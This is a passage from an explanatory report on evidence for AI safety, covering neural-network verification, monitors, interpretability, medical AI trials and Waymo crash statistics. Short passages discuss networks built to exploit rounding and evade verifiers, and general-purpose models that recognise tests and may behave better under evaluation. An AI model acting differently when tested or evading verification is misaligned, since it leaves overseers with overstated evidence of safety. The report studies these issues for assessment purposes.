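Random simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations found about 17 on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, 150 million simulations found only about seven.

Bak and Tran proved a modified system safe, but only when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner. The modified system rounded positions, directions and speeds before passing them to the networks. This left a finite number of cases, and a computer checked 3.7 million of them in 32 minutes. Changing a design so that it can be proved safe may therefore be more productive than trying to verify the original.

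### What verification tools can handle

Research groups compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem. The original attempts at some of these problems took days or never finished. The table gives the winner's results on six sets of problems.

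| Type of network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifiers chosen to include hard problems | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

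The overall success rate of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them involved text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Some properties also cover very small changes. In one set, the network must still recognise an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

The traffic sign results show that verification can find weaknesses that accuracy tests miss. The most accurate of the three networks recognised 96% of German test images. The winning tool found small changes to the images that violated 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Robustness tests can find similar failures, but only a proof can show that there are none within a given range of changes.

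The tools can also give wrong results. One established tool gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the winner gave one. An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but cannot check a report that a property holds this way. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer could run two independently written tools and investigate any disagreement.

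### Perception and computer arithmetic

Engineers can specify useful properties for some learned components. For the network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, one such property is that the estimate moves in the right direction as the sensor readings change. Perception is much harder to specify, because nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Developers usually prove instead that small changes to a particular photograph do not affect the result. Proofs for 1,000 photographs would cover only images nearly identical to those photographs, and not a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

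One set of problems in the competition uses a second network to draw a car at a chosen distance, with four other numbers varying the surroundings. The tool checks whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every drawing in a range. The winning tool proved eight of these 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof covers more varied images, but the developer still has to show that the drawings resemble what a real camera would capture, as with any simulator.

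A proof may also fail to apply to the network that runs in the product. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verification tools treat arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers. For example, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ should give 1, but in a common number format it gives 0 because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding the 1 gives the correct answer. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so their results can differ.

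Szász and colleagues built networks that detected such differences and changed their behaviour in response. Every verification tool they tested was vulnerable to these networks. In a network that nobody has sabotaged, rounding should matter mainly when the output is very close to a limit. A developer can reduce the risk by proving the property with a safety margin, or by using fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. An assessor should also check whether the proof covers the processor and number format in the finished product.

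### Proving the safeguard instead

Even if nobody can verify a learned component, engineers may be able to verify a simple program that monitors it and takes over when necessary. Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), while a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. The brakes take up to half a second to respond, then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

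20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

A monitor could apply the brakes whenever the gap shrinks to 35 metres plus a margin. Engineers could then prove that the car stops before a stationary object, whatever the neural network outputs. They would have to assume that the scanner is accurate, the object is visible in time, the road is dry and the car does not speed up before the brakes respond. If a wet road halved the braking force, the car would need 60 metres to stop. If a child stepped out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the assumption about visibility would be false, and no monitor could stop the car in time.

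This monitor would also brake for a drifting plastic bag, the ghost braking hazard that SMIRK's developers identified. Making it ignore plastic bags would again require perception, which is difficult to verify. The approach works better when the monitor needs only simple measurements and a safe alternative is available. For instance, an insulin pump could refuse any dose above a fixed hourly limit, which would protect the patient from an overdose but not from too little insulin. An aircraft cannot simply stop, so its backup controller has to be able to fly it.

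Such a monitor lets the developer make a narrower claim about the neural network in the safety case. The developer has to show only that the network does not cause harm in ways the monitor cannot prevent, rather than that it never drives towards an obstacle.

### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand. Its researchers asked Claude Code, a general programming agent, to write complete proofs for the theorem prover Coq. They report that such agents can replace specialised AI proof systems and get better results. *MAGS* (2026) states that language models have made verification "far less prohibitive". It uses several agents to write programs and check them against safety policies in Dafny, a language designed for verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies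 coding agents to security software written in SPARK.

Language models are suited to writing proofs because, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains, a model can propose many possible proofs and a conventional program rejects the incorrect ones. An assessor therefore needs to trust the program and the specification, but not the model.

The specification is now the more likely weak point. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it may prove something true but inadequate. For example, it could prove that the car brakes whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. A program that released the brakes a moment later would satisfy that specification, but the car would still hit the pedestrian. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including by fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated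 inputs).

For conventional software, the effort of writing proofs is probably no longer the main barrier. Developers still have to decide what to prove, justify their assumptions and persuade an authority to accept the tools. Making proofs easier to write helps much less with learned perception, because nobody has a complete specification to prove the system against.

### Evidence from inside a model

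Researchers also study how a model reaches its outputs. Lee and colleagues classify the findings as mechanistic evidence in their taxonomy. An attribution map might highlight the pixels that led a detector to report a pedestrian. In feature analysis, researchers look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates the network's activity into many such patterns.

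An explanation can look convincing without being faithful, where "faithful" means that it describes what the model did. If an attribution map indicates that a detector relied on a pedestrian's legs, researchers can test this by covering the legs and running the detector again. If its confidence falls from 90% to 20%, while covering an equal area elsewhere has almost no effect, the map is probably right. The test is imperfect because the detector's confidence may also fall if it never saw such a covered patch in training.

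Another test replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones. This erases what the model learned, so a faithful map should change greatly. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018, some popular methods produced maps that looked much the same as before. Those maps mostly reflected the outlines in the image, so they would have looked plausible whatever the model had learned.

To test a feature, researchers can strengthen or suppress the pattern and observe whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that different methods use incompatible measures, and that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. It also asks whether developers could find the same problems without studying the model's internals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise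 treats it as a research goal for methods that study internals to outperform those that use only inputs and outputs.

In a safety case, such evidence is more reliable for finding problems than for ruling them out. If attribution maps suggest that a detector relies on zebra crossings to recognise pedestrians, the developers can test it on pedestrians away from crossings and add training images if it fails. The new test results would then support the claim about the miss rate. Maps that show nothing suspicious add little, because they cover only the images examined and may not accurately show what the detector relies on.

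Internal evidence may be more valuable for general-purpose models that can recognise tests. Researchers could look for a feature that becomes active when a model appears to recognise a test, suppress that feature and repeat the test. If the model then behaves worse, the original results probably overstated its safety. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is only slightly reassuring, because the model may represent the same information in a feature the researchers did not find.

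## Clinical trials and studies with users

Tests, proofs and studies of a model's internals examine only the system itself, so they cannot show what happens when a doctor, driver or pilot uses it. A program that accurately marks collapsed lungs on X-rays may still help nobody if radiologists ignore its marks or would have noticed the collapse without it. Medicine has the most experience in measuring such effects because drugs raise the same problem.

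### Why medicine ranks studies by design

Medicine usually ranks evidence about a treatment by study design. Reviews that combine several randomised trials come first, then single randomised trials, then studies that compare groups without randomising them, then reports on individual patients. Expert opinion comes last. But the safety practitioners in Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey counted expert opinion among their most valued sources.

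The ranking reflects how easily something other than the treatment could explain the result. Suppose 2% of patients with a collapsed lung die at a hospital that uses the X-ray program, and 4% die at one that does not. The program may have saved lives, but the first hospital may also have younger patients or more radiologists on duty at night. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' X-rays go through the program. Any other differences between the two groups at the start, including ones nobody recorded, are then due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

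A retrospective accuracy test has no such comparison. It shows how often the program agrees with known diagnoses, but not whether radiologists act on its marks, whether patients get treatment sooner or whether earlier treatment helps them.

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. A trial in which half the patients are lost to follow-up can be weaker evidence than a careful study without randomisation, and few trials are large enough to detect rare harms.

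### From stored images to a randomised trial

Developers of a diagnostic AI can start with cheap studies and move on to more demanding ones.

| Study | What researchers do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the program on stored images with known diagnoses | Whether it works on images from elsewhere |
| External validation | Repeat the test with data from hospitals that took no part in development | How clinicians respond to its output |
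| Reader study | Ask clinicians to read the same stored images with and without the program | Whether they would read the same way in a busy clinic |
| Prospective study | Run the program on new patients as they arrive | Often, whether the program or something else caused any improvement |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients' images the program helps to read | Whether the result holds in other places and for later versions |

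In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI program on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a screening that did not detect them. The sample could suggest how many of these cancers the program might have caught. But because all the women had cancer, their images alone could not show how often the program would raise a false alarm.

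*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study that used AI as an extra reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. Three readers did better than two, and differences between patients could not explain this because the same women received both kinds of reading.

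Other studies without randomisation are harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on Germany's screening programme, where radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination. If they chose it more often for certain kinds of image, that could explain some of the difference in results.

### The MASAI trial

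In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden removed this choice by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

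The researchers checked for harm before the trial ended, with an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, so there was no sign that AI was reducing detection. The table gives the later results. Its detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

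| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also required 44% less reading by radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

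MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Even the worst value in that range is within the margin, so the trial met its main goal.

The MASAI trial recorded 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. This difference could easily be chance, so it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University nevertheless subtitled its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases". A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

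The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of the extra ones would otherwise have caused harm. The expert panel thought this likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. MASAI did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

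MASAI is therefore strong evidence that a Swedish screening programme can use this software to save radiologists' time without a large increase in missed cancers. It is weaker evidence about the version now on sale, because the trial used version 1.7. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to roughly 45% of interval cancers. The update probably did no harm, but the study was retrospective.

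### The Epic sepsis model

External validation can reveal serious problems long before a trial. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software, released a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis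 (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to official definitions and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic's figure did not show that the model would warn staff about patients they had not yet recognised as septic, which was what mattered to hospitals.

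Later studies confirmed the poor performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not safely rely on another hospital's result either.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version during 227,091 patient visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's figures, and it outperformed the first version at all four health systems.

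The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so copying a threshold between hospitals could cause many missed cases or needless alerts.

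These results may also overstate the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if clinicians had ordered tests and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. They also excluded 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the site, because the model gives unreliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

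### What reviews have found about cleared devices

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) is an early count of the evidence behind medical AI, based on the FDA's public summaries of 130 devices. Manufacturers had tested 126 of them only on past data. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study.

Later reviews covered many more devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices listed up to 2023, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review that ran to August 2024. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read summaries published up to July 2025. The newest count, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026),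 covers devices the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Review | Devices | Prospective studies | More than one site | Randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Wu and colleagues | 130 | 4 devices | 37 devices | Not given |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 53 of the 305 devices whose summaries described data collection | Median of 4 sites, for the 127 devices that listed them | 6 devices |
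| Review cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* | 903 | 8% of studies | Not given | 2% of studies |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | About 10% of devices, with little change over time | Rose from 20% to over 50% of devices | Not given |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 30 registered studies | Not given | Not given |

Testing at several sites has become much more common, but prospective testing has not. Li and colleagues also found that only 27% of summaries mentioned a test of clinicians working with the device, so for most devices the public evidence covers only the software.

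Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 devices (2.5%), and only three of these trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Nine had fewer than 100 participants.

The 2.5% is lower than Li and colleagues' 10% because it counts only registered trials, while a summary can mention a prospective study that nobody registered. It is probably also an underestimate, because Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials through links on FDA pages, which could miss trials that independent researchers ran later. MASAI tested an FDA-cleared program and is in the American trial register, but their list seems to omit it, since no trial on the list is identified as taking place in a single country outside the United States. Even if the count were several times higher, most devices would still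 have no trial.

### Should clearance require a trial?

Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is equivalent to an earlier one, but not that patients do better with either.

One argument for this arrangement is that some devices need no trial. If doctors already know how to use a measurement of the heart, a program that takes the same measurement mainly has to be accurate. Trials are also slow. Nearly five years passed between MASAI's first participant and its final results, and by then a newer version of the software existed. Requiring trials would delay useful programs as well as poor ones. Even when no trial has been published, the FDA may have seen evidence, since companies also do studies that they never publish.

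Critics reply that weak evidence can pass from one device to the next. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that companies have little reason to pay for a trial after clearance, when insurers may already cover the device. Li and colleagues found that devices whose summaries reported clinical testing had a first reported problem at less than half the rate of other devices, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

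Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requirements in three stages. Before clearance, a developer would test the device on stored data from varied patients. Around the time of clearance, the developer would run a prospective study with at least 500 participants. After clearance, the developer would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 participants, measuring outcomes that matter to patients.

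This would let useful products reach patients before the largest trial ends, but a fixed minimum of 2,000 participants is a poor guide to the size a trial needs. At MASAI's rates, 2,000 women would have about three interval cancers, too few for a comparison. The case for requiring a trial is strongest when software takes over part of a clinician's work, as in MASAI, because a test on stored images cannot show what happens to patients when the second reader is removed.

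### Utah's supervised prescribing

Utah is collecting evidence on an AI that makes an entire decision itself. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from approved treatments for the skin and does not handle severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision:

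- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes gathering evidence as the main reason for such pilots. Supervision usually loosens only after an AI reaches a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it. The state publishes the pilot agreements, requires monthly reports and checks the key figures.

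Having physicians review the AI's recommendations resembles a prospective study without a comparison group. It can show how often physicians disagree with the AI, but not whether its patients do better than those who see a doctor. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which leaves fewer than four disagreements per 100. A disagreement is more serious if the physician noticed that the rash was not acne than if they preferred a different cream. Physicians may also accept a reasonable suggestion they would not have made themselves. Asking them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would be a stricter test.

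The number of patients in each stage limits what it can show about serious errors. By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. That may be enough to justify the next stage for mild acne and creams with well-known side effects, but it would not be for drugs that can kill.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to check its output for the first 250 patients before it took effect, an average of only 1.3 patients per drug. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Utah has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions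 before it can advance.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that also needs FDA review.

### Drivers and pilots

Makers of cars and aircraft also study how people use their products, usually in simulators. For a car that can hand control back to its driver, the main questions are how long the driver takes to respond and how well they then drive.

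In an experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car at about 113 km/h, sometimes while reading, and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The typical driver took about 4.5 seconds when not reading and about 6 seconds when reading. But individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, long enough for the car to travel about 800 metres.

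A manufacturer that allowed only as much time as the typical driver needs would therefore leave too little for many others. A small experiment also provides little evidence about the slowest people. Even if all 26 drivers had taken over within some time limit, up to 11% of drivers in general could still be too slow. The volunteers knew they were in an experiment, whereas a driver on a real motorway might be asleep.

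Surprise also affects how well pilots respond to emergencies. In a study published in 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as stalls in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency unfolded as it did in their training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. A study in which pilots know what is coming may therefore overstate how good a safeguard they are. Boeing's tests of MCAS had a related weakness, because they left out the warnings that would accompany a real failure.

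Simulator experiments can randomly assign drivers, for example to read or to watch the road, but they measure reaction times and simulated collisions. Randomised trials that count real crashes are rare because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, and an automated car halves it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need about 4.7 billion miles in each group. With 10,000 cars per group, each driving 50,000 miles a year, that would take more than nine years, and any change to the software in that time would change what the trial was testing.

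Randomised trials also face practical obstacles. People choose their own cars, drivers know whether the car is driving itself, and pedestrians have not agreed to take part. An airline could hardly assign passengers at random to aircraft with and without a new warning system if it had good reason to think the system prevented crashes.

Researchers therefore mostly compare vehicles that already differ in equipment, as the IIHS study of pedestrian braking did. In medicine, such a study would rank below a randomised trial, because people who buy cars with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

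## Operating data and incident reports

A product in everyday use is used in more situations than any trial could include. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. To judge such a record, an assessor needs a count of harmful events and a measure of exposure, such as miles, flight hours or patients, but each kind of record has its own biases.

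| Artefact | Who produces it | What counts | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure log | The operator | Miles, hours or uses, ideally with the conditions and software version | The operator may keep it private or mix easy and hard conditions |
| Crash or incident report | The company, or the police for human drivers | Whatever the reporting rule covers | Companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers ignore |
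| Disengagement report | A company testing with a safety driver | The driver takes over or the system gives up control | Cautious drivers and hard routes raise the count |
| Device harm report | Manufacturers, hospitals, sometimes clinicians | A death, injury or malfunction that someone connects with the device | Nobody reports harm they do not trace to the device |
| Service history | The supplier of a reused component | Time in earlier products and known failures | Customers may replace a faulty part without telling the supplier |

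### How reporting rules shape the numbers

A robotaxi scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash until an amendment to the US rules on reporting automated-driving crashes took effect in 2025, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are. The amendment could also make robotaxis look as if they had improved when reports from before and after it are compared.

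The IIHS researchers spent much of their effort correcting for this. They removed hundreds of duplicate reports from 2021 to 2024, then discarded cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. Of the 736 crashes that remained, they judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies do not have to report their mileage and the others had not published theirs.

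Disengagement reports are even harder to interpret. California introduced them in the 2010s for companies testing automated cars on its roads. A company can lower its count by choosing easier routes or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, though waiting longer makes testing more dangerous. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but argue against extrapolating it to support a safety claim.

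A log can also contain too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a car's planned move. In a hypothetical log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell whether the monitor had missed four dangers or none. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Adding the detail takes work, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

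### How much driving a fatality claim needs

In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. This is the 3/n rule again, with 3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question of safety before the cars went on sale.

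Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Zhao and colleagues, citing the RAND study, say it takes about five billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers.

Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost the 275 million that the calculation requires, but the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. Waymo's crash statistics count crashes regardless of fault, so a count of deaths on the same basis would include this one. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so a count of one or two would be weak evidence of whether Waymo's rate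 is lower or higher than theirs.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow a comparison sooner. The table gives Waymo's figures through June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
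| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police records of passenger vehicles involved in crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They divide the number of crashed vehicles, not the number of crashes, by the total miles that passenger vehicles drove on the same roads. The two counts differ because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own rate is per vehicle, so the benchmark has to be too.

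Next, they raise the benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. But the airbag comparison also gives 82%, without any such correction, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain much of the result.

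The percentage reduction in each city depends more on the local human benchmark than on Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. It also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, which make up about half of its injury crashes.

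The researchers cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a fair measure of whether Waymo improves on today's traffic but a lenient test of whether it matches the "competent and careful" driver in the new UN rules. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles account for little of the gap.

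The 95% reduction in serious injuries is statistically significant, although it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to report separately. Waymo has also driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so all of these figures describe ordinary streets. The figures combine many versions of the software, which is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect but makes them weaker evidence about the current version.

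IIHS, which American insurers fund, reached similar conclusions from about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. The second reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers did their analysis independently but relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

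David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the results showed that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers would have.

### The freeway ban and recalls of November 2026

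Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company stopped freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

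The problem came back, with Waymo's cars involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also halted freeway rides in its other markets. Its freeway rides in California had already been halted once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

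On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which the company still had no fix at the end of that month except keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

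None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they could not have affected the 82% figure even if it had covered freeways. Even a hazard that did injure people might barely change the figure. If a new fault caused one injury crash every ten million miles, it would add 27 crashes to Waymo's 182 over 271.3 million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 80%. A road worker in a closed lane would reasonably want evidence about that particular fault.

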